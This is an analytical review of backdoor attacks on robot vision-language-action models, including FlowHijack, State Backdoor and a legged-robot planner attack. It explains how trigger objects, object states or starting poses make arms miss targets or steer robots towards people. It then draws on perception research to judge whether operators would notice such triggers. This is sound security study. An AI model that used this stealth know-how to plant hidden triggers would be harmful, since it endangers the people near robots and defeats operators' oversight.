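Zhan and colleagues use "stealthiness" to mean that the backdoor stays inactive when the trigger is absent. That helps hide it from a tester, but the definition doesn't cover whether an operator would notice the trigger when it is in view. An operator would probably notice the knife sooner or later, since the agent picks it up and carries it across the room. The agents also write out their reasoning, and in Zhan and colleagues' example of an activated backdoor, the agent writes, "I see a knife in the environment, which satisfies the KNIFE law." An operator who read that in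 the log would link the failure to the knife at once, but would have no such clue with an arm that outputs only movements.

### An everyday object in the wrong place

An everyday object doesn't fit every scene. Scene consistency is how well an object's identity, place, size and state match what people expect in that kind of scene, and a familiar object can match poorly on any of the four. Neither *BEAT* nor *TrojanRobot* reports viewer ratings, so the placements below are estimates.

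| Scene | What fits | What does not | Scene consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knife on a kitchen counter | Identity, place, size and state | Nothing | High |
| A yellow disc on a workbench | Size and state | It has no obvious use there | Middling |
| A knife on a sofa | Identity (for a home), size and state | Place | Low |

The trigger knives in *BEAT* count as context-aware because they lay in realistic places, such as kitchen and living-room tabletops, during training and the main tests. The knife on the sofa is the result of the attack, not the trigger.

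The disc is the hardest object to rate because how well it fits depends on the scene. On a cluttered bench, it might pass for something somebody forgot to put away. If the arm's task is to clear up rubbish, a viewer might even mistake the disc for rubbish and wonder why the arm ignores it. The disc would stand out on a bare bench. The knife's rating can change too, since a plate and an apple core beside it on the sofa would explain why it is there.

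These differences seem to matter much less to the agent than to people. In a separate test, Zhan and colleagues put knives in bathrooms, gardens, supermarkets, garages and hallways, where the agent had not seen one in training. The backdoor still activated 92.3% of the time. Like the red flowers beside vehicles, a trigger can work well and still look out of place, so a high ASR is no evidence that an object fits its scene.

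An object's rating can also change without the object moving. A cup on a counter has the right identity, place and size, and turning it over changes only its state.

People may still notice an object that fits the scene. Scene consistency describes what people expect of kitchens in general, but owners also know what belongs where in their own kitchens. A parent who keeps the knives in a locked drawer would immediately notice one on the counter.

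## Ordinary states of a scene as triggers: the FlowHijack experiments

An attacker has to bring a sticker or a compact disc into the room, but can turn over a cup that is already there. FlowHijack, which An and colleagues presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, uses changes like this as triggers.

They want a trigger to be physically plausible, so that it could easily occur where the robot works, and to leave the perceived objective unchanged. They propose two kinds of trigger:

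- An object-state trigger is the condition of an object, such as an upside-down cup, a cup with its lid on or an open drawer.
- A scene-semantic trigger is something in the background, such as a potted plant, a white bag, or a person wearing a watch or a plaid shirt.

An and colleagues decided against trigger words because the user writes the instructions, and because the wording has little effect on the model they attacked. When they deleted "bowl" from "put the bowl on the plate", the arm still put the bowl on the plate.

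### Does the task still look the same?

Whether a trigger changes the perceived objective depends on the task. The table applies this idea to examples from FlowHijack. The last three rows combine triggers and tasks listed in the paper, and the experiments may not have included those combinations.

| Trigger | Task | Does the task look different? |
|---|---|---|
| Upside-down cup | Open the middle drawer of the cabinet | No |
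| Cup with its lid on | Put the blue bowl on the empty plate | No |
| White bag in the background | Put the ink bottle on the white paper | No |
| Open drawer | Put the ink bottle on top of the cabinet | No, though the drawer could get in the way |
| Open drawer | Open the middle drawer of the cabinet | Yes, if it is the same drawer, because nothing is left to do |
| Marker with its cap off | Put the marker on top of the cabinet | Perhaps, because the cap may have to go there too |

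An and colleagues describe their real-world object-state triggers as states of "task-irrelevant objects". That is true of the cup in the first two rows, but the marker in the last row is the object the arm has to move.

The condition is also easy to meet. A white block of pixels in the corner of the image meets it, because the block doesn't change what anyone thinks the arm is doing. A picture of a bomb on the kitchen counter would meet it too. The cup has an advantage over the bomb because it is plausible, but An and colleagues don't measure plausibility.

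A robot may also be carrying out a different task from the one the person watching it has in mind. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in view. The models' success rate dropped nearly to zero, and they tended to carry out the original task. They seem to infer much of the objective from the picture, whereas a person learns it from the instruction, so an object that the operator considers irrelevant to the task can still affect what the robot does.

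### How the arm comes to miss

The attack targets π0 ("pi zero"), an open VLA that produces movements by flow matching. The model starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they describe a movement. In training it sees points on a straight line between the random numbers ε and the correct movement A:

A^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

Here τ marks the position on the line, from 0 (only noise) to 1 (the finished movement). The model learns to predict the direction along the line, A − ε. Suppose the gripper should move 10 cm and the random starting number is 2. The correct direction is then 8, which takes the number from 2 at τ = 0 to 10 at τ = 1. If the model predicted 9 instead, the gripper would move 11 cm and might close beside the bowl.

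When the trigger is in view, the model retrained by FlowHijack uses these steps to produce a different movement at roughly the normal speed. In one variant, the arm goes to a fixed pose and stays there, which an operator would notice quickly. In the subtler variant, every movement is slightly off, and the arm narrowly misses its target.

### A white block against an upside-down cup

For comparison, An and colleagues adapted the attack from *BadVLA* to π0 and tested both it and FlowHijack with three kinds of trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of triggered tasks that failed for any reason. The table shows the results for the BadVLA attack and the subtler variant of FlowHijack on four suites of simulated tasks.

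| Trigger | Attack | LIBERO-10 | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White pixel block | Older attack | 95.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| White pixel block | FlowHijack | 86.7% | 93.1% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Object state | Older attack | 62.2% | 11.2% | 68.9% | 13.4% |
| Object state | FlowHijack | 64.4% | 100% | 73.1% | 91.1% |
| Scene semantic | Older attack | 67.1% | 11.7% | 71.1% | 15.3% |
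| Scene semantic | FlowHijack | 88.9% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

Both attacks worked well with the white block. With object states, the older attack reached between 11.2% and 68.9%, and FlowHijack between 64.4% and 100%. The older attack failed catastrophically on only two of the four suites, although An and colleagues say that it "fails catastrophically" with context-aware triggers. With object states, FlowHijack led by about two points on LIBERO-10 and about four on LIBERO-Object. The older attack did slightly better than FlowHijack with scene-semantic triggers on LIBERO-Object.

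These small gaps mean very little. An and colleagues don't give the number of triggered trials, but 16 of the 26 rates below 100% in their full results are multiples of 1/45, so each rate probably comes from about 45 trials. In that case, the difference between 62.2% and 64.4% is one trial, and the 95% confidence interval for 64.4% runs from about 50% to 77%. The paper also gives two rates for what appears to be the same model on LIBERO-Spatial, 91.1% in one table and 100% in another.

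When the trigger was an object state instead of the white block, FlowHijack's own success rate fell from 86.7% to 64.4% on LIBERO-10 and from 95.5% to 73.1% on LIBERO-Object. On the other two suites, it was as high or higher. An attacker who gives up the patch can therefore lose some reliability, though less than the older attack's results would suggest.

### Why the older attack did badly

The older attack trains the vision part of the model to represent triggered images very differently from clean ones. An and colleagues think this conflicts with what that part has already learned. A model can recognize cups more easily if it represents an upright cup and an upside-down one almost identically, so it learns to ignore the difference that the attack relies on. This is a hypothesis, and they did not measure how similarly π0 represents the two cups.

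Research on other models gives the idea some support. *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (2024) tested nine open models and found that they recognized objects very well but were consistently worse at identifying physical states, such as whether an apple was whole or sliced. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai and Kurita, 2025) asked models to identify states such as open or closed, match them to images and describe what had changed between two images. Most of the open-weight models did no better than chance at getting all three right.

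But insensitivity to states can't explain all the results in the table. A potted plant in the background is a new object rather than a new state of an existing one, so a model should distinguish it more easily from an empty background. Yet the older attack did just as badly with scene-semantic triggers on LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Spatial. On the other two suites, it reached more than 60% with both kinds of trigger. Differences between the suites, or between the particular triggers used in them, probably matter as well.

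FlowHijack made the arm respond to which way up the cup was, so this information must reach the part of π0 that produces movements.

### How many failures the backdoor caused

*SilentDrift* measures the fall in success relative to the clean success rate, which corrects for some of the tasks the arm would have failed anyway. The table gives this measure for the object-state results.

| Suite | Attack | Failures without the trigger | Failures with the trigger (ASR) | Relative fall in success |
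|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | Older attack | 25.3% | 62.2% | 49% |
| LIBERO-10 | FlowHijack | 17.2% | 64.4% | 57% |
| LIBERO-Goal | Older attack | 5.6% | 11.2% | 6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | FlowHijack | 2.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Object | Older attack | 3.3% | 68.9% | 68% |
| LIBERO-Object | FlowHijack | 1.2% | 73.1% | 73% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Older attack | 4.9% | 13.4% | 9% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | FlowHijack | 4.0% | 91.1% | 91% |

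The correction changes FlowHijack's results little except on LIBERO-10, where the tasks are so hard that the arm often fails without a trigger. The corrected results also show that the older attack had almost no effect on LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Spatial.

It doesn't remove failures that the cup itself might cause, for instance by hiding part of the bowl. To count those, someone would have to run an untampered π0 many times with the cup upside down. An and colleagues report no success rate for such a test, but their supplement shows an untampered π0 opening the drawer with an upside-down cup in the scene, so the cup doesn't always stop the arm.

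Adding a cup to a scene probably doesn't often stop an untampered model from completing its task if the bowl and plate stay where they are. Fei and colleagues rearranged the objects in the LIBERO tasks and added new ones, and the success rate of an untampered π0 fell from 94.2% to 70.4%. When they tested the two changes separately, adding objects had only a marginal effect on π0. Most of the loss came from moving the objects that the arm had to handle.

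An and colleagues trained a control model without the part of the method that plants the backdoor, and they report an ASR of 0% for it on every suite. This result is hard to interpret because the same model failed 15.6% of the LIBERO-10 tasks with no trigger in view. If it failed at that rate with the trigger present, the chance of it completing 45 trials without a failure would be less than 1 in 2,000. They may have left ordinary failures out of this comparison, in which case "ASR" means different things in different parts of the paper.

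### Turning the cup back over

The strongest evidence that FlowHijack responds to an object's state, and not just its presence, is a test with the same cup in three positions. On LIBERO-Goal, the attack success rate was high when the cup was upside down and about 10% when it was upright or on its side.

Ten per cent is still more than the 2.2% of tasks that the model failed without a trigger. The cup's presence may cause a few failures, or the backdoor may sometimes activate for the wrong state. With so few trials, the difference could also be partly chance.

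An and colleagues also moved the cup to two other places and changed its size. The ASR stayed at 95% or more in all three places, and above 95% when the cup was half or twice its original size. It fell to 21% when the cup was 1% of its original size. They take these results as a sign that the model has learned what an upside-down cup is, rather than relying on a few pixels. The first two results support that, but a cup at 1% of its size may be too small for the model's camera to show which way up it is.

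These tests used only the cup and LIBERO-Goal, the suite on which the cup had worked every time. There is no similar test for the scene-semantic triggers, so it is unknown whether a backdoor that responds to a plaid shirt would also respond to a striped one. If it did, visitors might set it off by accident.

A selective trigger is harder to find by chance, but easier to confirm once an operator suspects the cup. Suppose the arm has begun to fail half the time, and the cup or a loose gripper could be the cause. The operator runs the task six times, turning the cup over between runs. If the gripper is at fault and the failures are random, the arm will fail on all three upside-down runs and no others about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). If the arm has a backdoor that always responds to an upside-down cup, and it otherwise fails 10% of the time, the same pattern will appear about 73% of the time (0.9³).

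### A missed grasp on a real arm

An and colleagues also tried FlowHijack on a Franka arm, a common research robot, with five tasks at a desk and five in a kitchen. They say the backdoored models kept their high performance on ordinary tasks and consistently failed when the trigger was present. They give no success rates or trial counts, so these experiments show that the attack can work on a real arm but not how often.

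The FlowHijack paper describes two failures. When a white bag was in the background, the arm drifted off course, hovered away from the ink bottle and missed it. When the lid was on a cup, the gripper stopped short of the rim of the blue bowl and closed on air. Someone watching either failure would see a robot miss an object, which robots often do without a backdoor.

Even a good model fails more often when objects have been moved. A newer model in *RoboSeed* (2026) completed 96.75% of the standard LIBERO tasks but only 79.08% of those with a changed object layout. An operator in a kitchen where people keep moving the bowls would get used to seeing the arm fail about one time in five.

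An and colleagues call the malicious movements "behaviorally indistinguishable from normal actions", and they support this with measurements of the model and the arm. In their plot of one simulated task, the gripper's speed rose and fell smoothly in both the normal run and the FlowHijack run, while a cruder version of the attack made the arm jerk and more than tripled its top speed. The plotted speed peaks at 6 to 7 metres per second in the normal run, which is far too fast for an arm working at a table, so the scale may be wrong. A smooth movement gives the operator no warning before the gripper closes on nothing, but she can still see that the bowl hasn't moved.

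An and colleagues ran no tests with human observers, so they did not measure whether people would notice anything odd in the scenes or be able to explain the arm's failures. They cite Liu and colleagues' work on contextual backdoors for the claim that people would find these triggers exceptionally difficult to detect.

### A robot's starting pose

An attacker can also trigger a backdoor without changing any object in the scene. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the arm's starting pose, meaning the angles of its six joints, as the trigger. They imagine the attacker as a maintenance technician, who has good reasons to set those joints.

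They put the backdoor into five models and tested them on a small 3D-printed arm with five real tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. The ASR (the share of triggered runs in which the task failed) ranged from 89.5% to 98.3%. Two attacks triggered by visible objects, based on *BadVLA* and *TrojanRobot*, reached 35.8% to 76.2% on the same tasks. Guo and colleagues report 100 trials per task, though a rate such as 98.3% can't come from exactly 100 trials.

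In simulation, the starting pose had no clear advantage. All three attacks had an ASR between about 80% and 90% on three LIBERO suites. On the suite of long tasks, one model failed 51.7% of its runs without the trigger and 45.7% with it. Under FlowHijack's definition, this is an ASR of 45.7%, even though the arm did slightly better with the trigger.

The larger problem is that many robot models fail from an unfamiliar starting pose whether or not they have a backdoor. When Fei and colleagues changed the starting pose, the success rate of an untampered π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. The success rate of the newer model in *RoboSeed* fell less, from 96.75% to 60.77%. Guo and colleagues looked for small changes of pose, which may be easier for a model to handle. But they don't report how an untampered model performs from the trigger pose, so some of the 94% to 96% ASR they measured for π0 on the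 real arm could come from failures that would happen without a backdoor.

Another of their experiments suggests that difficulty with strange poses can't fully explain the effect. They proposed using the same method as a watermark, so that the owner of a dataset could tell whether someone had trained a model on it. They put the arm in a series of candidate poses, including the planted trigger, and ranked the poses by how closely the model's response matched the planted behaviour. The trigger pose came first 97.3% of the time on average, which would not be expected if the model merely handled strange poses badly.

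Guo and colleagues argue that the trigger pose is stealthy by showing pictures of it beside pictures of visible triggers. The pose adds nothing to the scene, unlike the visible triggers, which add a coloured object. Guo and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare an arm in its usual pose with one in the trigger pose.

The FlowHijack experiments also limited the total change in the joint angles to keep the pose inconspicuous, but equal changes can look very different. If an arm is 40 cm long, turning the shoulder by 5 degrees moves the gripper about 3.5 cm. Turning a wrist joint 8 cm from the end by the same angle moves it about 0.7 cm. The operator can see the whole arm in either case, but she would have to remember how it usually starts to notice the change, and she would need a reason to think that a few centimetres mattered to suspect it.

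### Stones under a robot's feet

Zhang and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot exploring a room with a green sphere, which it may approach, and a blue cylinder that stands for a person. Once the robot crosses the patch of stones and its planner detects the pressure pattern, it starts choosing routes towards the cylinder.

The planner can't recognize the stones from unusual pressure alone, because starting, stopping and bumping into walls also cause it. It also receives a map and a record of the objects it has seen, which Zhang and colleagues think help it tell the stones from a collision. The planner missed about a quarter of the real triggers, responded to a few false ones, and chose the attacker's target in 1 of 80 ordinary cases.

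The one error in 80 is a rate per decision, and a robot makes many decisions in a run. If each ordinary decision independently had a 1 in 80 chance of going wrong, a robot that made 100 of them would head for the person at least once in about 72% of runs. A tester would then have a good chance of seeing the behaviour without any stones in the room. The true rate could be much lower or higher, since the estimate depends on a single error. Repeated decisions could also help the attacker, because a robot makes several while crossing the patch, and each gives the backdoor another chance to activate.

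Zhang and colleagues tested the planner's written decisions and did not measure how often complete runs succeeded. They show some simulated runs in which the robot turned towards the cylinder after crossing the stones, but they treat these as demonstrations, partly because the robot didn't always cross the patch. They have not yet tried the attack on a real robot.

A patch of stones on an indoor floor looks stranger than an upside-down cup on a kitchen counter, and somebody might sweep it up before the robot reached it. Nobody would notice the stones on a gravel path, but the robot would meet similar ground there so often that the backdoor might activate all the time.

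## How people perceive objects that fit or do not fit a scene

Psychologists have studied mismatches between objects and their surroundings since the 1970s, mostly by showing people pictures and asking what they saw. These experiments, which did not involve backdoors, measured how easily people find an object and how easily they judge it out of place. The objects people have the most trouble finding are often the ones they most easily judge out of place.

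### Five ways to be out of place

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, proposed that five relations distinguish an ordinary scene from a jumble of unrelated objects. They illustrated each relation with a fire hydrant that violates it:

- Support: most objects rest on a surface, but this hydrant floats in the air.
- Interposition: solid objects hide what is behind them, but the building in the background shows through this hydrant.
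- Probability: some objects rarely appear in some scenes, and this hydrant is in a kitchen.
- Position: an object can suit the scene and still be in the wrong spot, like a hydrant on top of a mailbox in a street.
- Size: this hydrant looks larger than a building.

A viewer has to know what the object is to spot the last three violations, which correspond to identity, place and size, three of the four parts of scene consistency. The fourth part, state, has no equivalent in the list. People often suggested a 180-degree rotation as a sixth relation, but Biederman and colleagues left it out because turning an object over changes the features by which people recognize it but not its relation to its surroundings. An upside-down cup therefore falls outside their scheme.

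### Finding an object in a single glance

In the first experiment, 96 students looked at line drawings of streets, kitchens, farms and other settings. A student read the name of an object, looked at a point on the screen, and saw a drawing for 150 milliseconds, too short a time for the eyes to move to a second point. A dot then marked one spot, and the student said whether the named object had been there.

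The students missed 45.0% of the objects that violated at least one relation, compared with 24.9% of objects in normal positions. The table gives their sensitivity (d′) for each violation, corrected for the object's size, its distance from where they were looking, and how much surrounding lines camouflaged it.

| What was wrong with the object | d′ for finding it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.70 |
| Interposition | 1.77 |
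| Probability | 1.42 |
| Support | 1.24 |
| Position | 1.05 |
| Size | 0.61 |

The students were by far the worst at detecting objects of the wrong size. Their d′ of 0.61 and the false-alarm rate of 27% for these trials imply that they found about half of these objects, compared with about three-quarters of the normal ones.

A sofa floating in the street did not make a normal hydrant on the pavement harder to find. Biederman and colleagues concluded that viewers grasp the scene as usual, but that their expectations about it then interfere with recognizing an object that violates them, or at least don't help. People also had this difficulty when they looked straight at the object, so poor peripheral vision can't fully explain it.

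Visibility also affected whether the students noticed an object. They missed small objects more often than large ones, and distant or camouflaged objects more often than clear ones near the centre of their gaze.

### Judging that something is wrong

The second experiment used almost the same drawings but a different task. The dot now came before the drawing, so the 48 viewers knew where to look and which object they would see there. They pressed one key if the object looked normal and another if it violated any of the five relations.

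The viewers caught 88% of the violations and wrongly reported one for 10.3% of the normal objects, which gives a d′ of about 2.4. They did much worse with interposition than with the other four types of violation. Objects with two or three violations were generally easier to judge than objects with one, whereas in the first experiment extra violations had generally made an object harder to find. Once the viewers knew where to look, the object's size on the screen and its distance from the centre no longer affected their answers.

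When an object doesn't fit a scene, the mismatch can make it harder to notice for people who don't know where it is, but easier to recognize as out of place once they do. An operator may overlook a strange object on a crowded bench, then find it obviously strange as soon as a colleague points to it.

An operator would probably score much lower than 88%. Biederman and colleagues explained the five violations to their viewers, showed them examples, and told them after every trial whether they were right. The violations were also easy to see, with an average obviousness rating of 8.9 out of 10. A hydrant on a mailbox, for example, is much more extreme than a knife on a sofa.

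False alarms would also be a problem. If someone glanced once at each of 50 ordinary objects in a kitchen and had the same error rate, she would wrongly judge about five to be out of place. She would make fewer mistakes with more time, but a real kitchen also contains objects that are out of place for innocent reasons.

### Scene grammar

Biederman and colleagues compared a misplaced object to a faulty sentence such as "he smiled the baby". Melissa Võ has developed this comparison into "scene grammar", her term for people's knowledge of how objects usually go together. For example, soap generally appears on sinks (Vision Sciences Society symposium programme, 2022). Võ suggests that clusters of objects, especially "anchor objects", guide people when they search, as when someone who wants soap looks for the sink first.

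Researchers in this field call an object of the wrong kind a semantic violation, and an object of the right kind in the wrong place a syntactic one. Hwang, Wang and Pomplun (2011) give a microscope in a kitchen as an example of the first and a cocktail glass floating in a kitchen as an example of the second. They also count unusual orientations as syntactic violations, so an upside-down cup could qualify if people find it unusual. (Biederman and colleagues used the words differently and treated position as semantic.)

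Semantic violations also affect the brain's electrical activity. About 400 milliseconds after a person sees an object that doesn't belong, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative peak, much like the one that follows a word that doesn't fit its sentence. Researchers can record this peak without asking the viewer any questions, so similar recordings could help show whether a supposedly inconspicuous trigger seems odd to people who never mention it, though not whether they suspect tampering.

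### Does a fitting scene help people see an object?

People name a sandcastle more accurately on a beach than on a football field. Davenport and Potter reported this kind of effect in 2004. Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, found that people perceived objects more accurately in typical settings, and perceived settings more accurately when the objects in them were plausible. People also perceived objects more accurately alongside related objects, whatever the setting, so a cup may be easier to recognize beside a saucer even in an odd place.

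*Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports that people perceived objects that fit a scene less well than objects that didn't. Across two online experiments with 300 participants, people were worse at detecting changes to fitting objects and less accurate at telling them apart in a test designed to rule out guessing. The paper proposes that the brain does less processing of an object it has already predicted.

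Guessing may account for part of the disagreement. Someone who glimpses a pale lump on a beach can say "sandcastle" and usually be right without seeing any detail. Biederman and colleagues found signs of such guessing in their first experiment. When the named object was absent, students were more likely to report it if it suited the scene (such as a frying pan in a kitchen) than if it didn't (such as a truck in a kitchen).

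Naming an object also requires less detail than noticing a change in it. A person could recognize a cup on the counter immediately because cups belong there, and for the same reason never check whether it is upright. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, but it would be consistent with both sets of results.

### Do odd objects attract the eye?

A trigger that looks out of place would be much riskier for the attacker if people's eyes went straight to it. Loftus and Mackworth argued in *Cognitive Determinants of Fixation Location During Picture Viewing* (1978) that something like this happens. They recorded people's eye movements and found long jumps, of about 6.5 to 8 degrees of visual angle, to objects that didn't belong in the picture. On a screen 60 cm away, 7 degrees is about 7 cm. They concluded that people had detected the oddity in their peripheral vision before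 looking at it directly.

Critics pointed out that the odd objects may also have been more striking in shape or contrast than the ordinary ones. If so, people might have looked at them early without noticing that they were odd.

Later experiments often failed to find that inconsistent objects attract the eyes early. De Graef, Christiaens and d'Ydewalle (1990), in *Perceptual Effects of Scene Context on Object Identification*, found no sign of it, and neither did Henderson, Weeks and Hollingworth (1999), in *The Effects of Semantic Consistency on Eye Movements During Complex Scene Viewing*. The second paper concluded that an object's appearance, rather than its meaning, guides the eyes at first. Võ and Henderson got similar results in 2009 and 2011. But Bonitz and Gordon found in 2008 that people looked at inconsistent objects sooner than at consistent ones.

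The choice of comparison object may explain some of the disagreement. *The Elephant in the Room* (2017) divides fitting objects into those that reveal what is happening in the scene and those that add little. People looked at the revealing objects first, and they looked at inconsistent objects earlier than at unimportant fitting ones, although the experiments never put those last two kinds in direct competition. Experiments are therefore more likely to find that people look at odd objects early if they compare them with unimportant objects than with revealing ones. Someone watching a robot would probably look at the arm before a yellow disc on the bench, and might look at the disc before an ordinary pencil.

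Findings are much more consistent about what happens once people look at an object. Even the studies that found no early attraction to inconsistent objects found that people looked at them longer. Biederman and colleagues cite measurements by Friedman (1979), in which first looks at improbable objects lasted 650 milliseconds on average, 350 milliseconds longer than those at likely ones. They doubted that recognizing an odd object takes that much longer, and attributed most of the extra time to interest. People also remember improbable objects well, but remember the other things in the scene less well.

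That memory could later help an operator work out why the robot failed. She might recall the strange disc on the bench and test it, whereas she may not remember a trigger that fit the scene. But she might also blame a strange object that had nothing to do with the failure.

### Missing a change in plain view

An attacker who turns over a cup changes a scene that its owner has seen many times. People are bad at noticing such changes when something interrupts their view. *To See Or Not To See* (Rensink, O'Regan and Clark, 1996) demonstrated this with a "flicker" technique. Viewers saw a photograph of a real scene alternate repeatedly with an altered version, each shown for 240 milliseconds and followed by a blank screen for 80 milliseconds. In the altered version, something had appeared or disappeared, changed colour, or moved.

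Without the blanks, the change would produce a flash or jump at one spot and draw the eye. The blanks make the whole picture flash at once, which hides that signal, so viewers have to search the scene bit by bit. This failure to see changes is called change blindness. For one picture, viewers needed more than 40 alternations on average to find a large change, or about 26 seconds of active searching at the timings above.

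The full paper, also called *To See or Not to See* (1997), rules out poor visibility as the cause by showing that people found the change much faster when given a verbal cue. Rensink and colleagues concluded that people see a change only if they are attending to the thing that changes. They later wrote in *On the Failure to Detect Changes in Scenes Across Brief Interruptions* that people struggle to notice changes even when they expect them.

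An owner who leaves the kitchen for an hour is interrupted for much longer than 80 milliseconds and, unlike the people in the experiments, has no reason to look for a change. She may still feel sure she would notice one, since most people believe they take in the whole scene in front of them. Levin, Momen, Drivdahl and Simons called this overconfidence "change blindness blindness" in 2000.

Hollingworth and Henderson (2000), in *Semantic Informativeness Mediates the Detection of Changes in Natural Scenes*, found that people detected changes to objects that did not fit the scene more readily than changes to objects that did. This advantage remained in a third experiment, where it no longer helped to learn that the odd object tended to change and keep checking it. Looking at the odd objects more could not fully explain the advantage either. They concluded that an object's fit with the scene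 affects whether people retain it from one view to the next.

Visual prominence may matter more than meaning for this task. In the change-detection experiment in *The Elephant in the Room*, people were best at finding changes that stood out visually, and meaning had only a small additional effect. A red mug appearing on a white counter would stand out. Turning over a white cup would not change its colour or position, and might barely change its outline.

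### The giant toothbrush

Wrong size caused the most misses in the 1982 drawings, but those students got only a single glance at each one. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (2017), Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues gave 60 people one second and let them move their eyes. Each person searched 42 computer-generated scenes for a named object, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. Half the scenes contained the object, and in a third of those the researchers had enlarged it to three or four times its proper size but left it in its usual place.

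In classic search tasks, where people look for simple shapes on a plain background, larger targets are easier to find. In this experiment, however, people missed giant objects more often than normal-sized ones. Among the 30 objects that most people could easily name when shown alone, they missed 29% of the giant ones and 16% of the normal ones. Across all the objects, d′, a measure of how well people detect a target, was 2.09 for normal objects and 1.68 for giant ones.

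Eye tracking showed that people often looked at the giant toothbrush without realizing they had found it. When they looked at or near the target object, they missed 24% of the giant objects and 12% of the normal-sized ones. Eckstein and colleagues also enlarged entire scenes, making the toothbrush as big on the screen as the giant one while keeping it in proportion to the sink. People found these toothbrushes nearly every time, so the mismatch with the scene must have caused the misses.

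Eckstein and colleagues regard this as a side effect of a useful habit. People searching for a toothbrush ignore things of the wrong size, which saves time and prevents mistakes. They compared people with three neural networks that detect objects, including Faster R-CNN, which Gu and colleagues had used for their road signs. None of the networks was less likely to detect an object when it was giant, but Faster R-CNN gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near someone's hand was a mobile phone, a kind of error that people rarely made.

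An and colleagues found that their upside-down cup still worked as a trigger at twice its normal size. Someone searching for a cup might overlook an even larger one, although it would look absurd once they recognized it. If the same is true of triggers, an implausible object could sometimes be harder to find than a plausible one.

But people adapted, and the gap between giant and normal objects had narrowed by the last seven trials. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each person saw only about seven giants in the whole experiment, and so about one in those last trials. Still, the improvement suggests that a few examples might teach reviewers to check for objects of the wrong size.

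Participants in the experiment also knew what object to look for. An operator doesn't know what the trigger is, so she can't rule out objects for being too big.

### Upright, upside down, open or closed

Little research has examined object states. The experiments above varied the object, its position and its size, but none compared an open drawer with a closed one or a cup with and without its lid.

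The closest evidence comes from Hollingworth and Henderson's *Accurate Visual Memory for Previously Attended Objects in Natural Scenes*, which tracked people's eyes and changed an object after they had looked at it and then looked away. People detected when the object had rotated, and they could also tell the two orientations apart in a later memory test. So people can remember an object's orientation, at least if they have looked at it. This is consistent with the flicker experiments, because viewers there had to find a change that might be in something they had not yet attended to.

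The result means that having looked at the cup beforehand should help the owner of the kitchen arm notice a change. If she drank from it that morning, she may well realize that someone has turned it over. A visitor seeing the counter for the first time has no earlier view to compare it with, and can judge only whether upside-down cups are normal there.

Moving the camera can change how an object looks even when the object's state stays the same. From directly above, an upside-down cup may look like a plain disc, and an operator who sees only that view might not know that it is a cup. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) tested objects seen from several angles, including angles that make them hard to recognize, and again found that people named objects more accurately in matching scenes.

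### What should be noticed and what should seem odd

These experiments suggest that an object is easier to notice when it is large, clear of clutter and near where a person is already looking. A change also helps if the person sees it happen. Whether an object seems odd depends on its identity, place and size relative to the scene. Oddness holds people's attention once they have found the object, but it doesn't reliably lead them to it.

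The table applies this to some of the triggers from earlier sections and one invented example. These are predictions, since the experiments used other objects and mostly pictures.

| Object | Would it catch the eye? | Would it seem odd once seen? |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on a stop sign | Probably, because of its contrast | Yes on a clean sign, less so among graffiti |
| Knife on a kitchen counter | Only if it is prominent or near the task | Hardly |
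| Yellow disc on a workbench | Probably, because of its colour | Perhaps |
| Cup four times the normal size | Probably, though people searching for a cup may dismiss it | Yes |
| Upside-down cup | Little more than an upright one | Perhaps slightly, depending on the kitchen |

A context-aware trigger should therefore have its main advantage after someone has seen it. People have one less reason to keep looking at an object that fits the scene, and may find later changes to it harder to detect. But fitting the scene doesn't make an object small or faint, and in a brief glance people may even find it more easily than an object that doesn't belong.

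Finding an object odd is also a weaker reaction than being suspicious of it. The viewers who pressed the "violation" key for a hydrant on a mailbox were reporting that hydrants don't belong there. Nobody asked them who might have put it there or whether it could make a machine fail.

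## How attention to a task hides other things in view

In most of those experiments, people only had to look at a picture or search it. An operator has to follow a robot arm, and people who are following one thing often miss another in full view. This is called inattentional blindness. Unlike change blindness, it doesn't depend on comparing two views, so people can miss an object that stays in sight and never changes.

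### Counting passes

For *Gorillas in our midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris filmed two teams of three players, one in white shirts and one in black, each passing its own basketball. Viewers counted one team's passes. About 45 seconds into the 75-second video, either a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit took five seconds to walk through the game. Afterwards the researchers asked viewers four increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen.

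Of the 192 viewers, 46% missed her. Half of the 192 watched videos in which the researchers had overlaid separate recordings, making the players look transparent. Among those who watched ordinary videos, 33% missed her. The table shows how many people in this second group noticed her.

| Who walked through | Counting all passes, white team | Counting all passes, black team | Separate counts of bounced and thrown passes, white team | Separate counts, black team |
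|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with umbrella | 100% | 58% | 83% | 58% |
| Gorilla | 42% | 83% | 50% | 58% |

Each figure comes from only 12 people, so the 42% represents five viewers, and the true rate could be from about 15% to 72%. The comparisons across all the videos are more reliable. In one of these, keeping two counts instead of one lowered the share who noticed from 64% to 45%.

In an extra version, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest. Six of its 12 viewers missed the gorilla.

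The gorilla crossed the path of the ball more than once, so people missed it even though they were looking where it was. The task seems to have hidden it. In an earlier experiment by Ulric Neisser and a colleague, only 6 of 28 people following a game reported seeing a woman with an umbrella, but people who watched without a task always noticed her.

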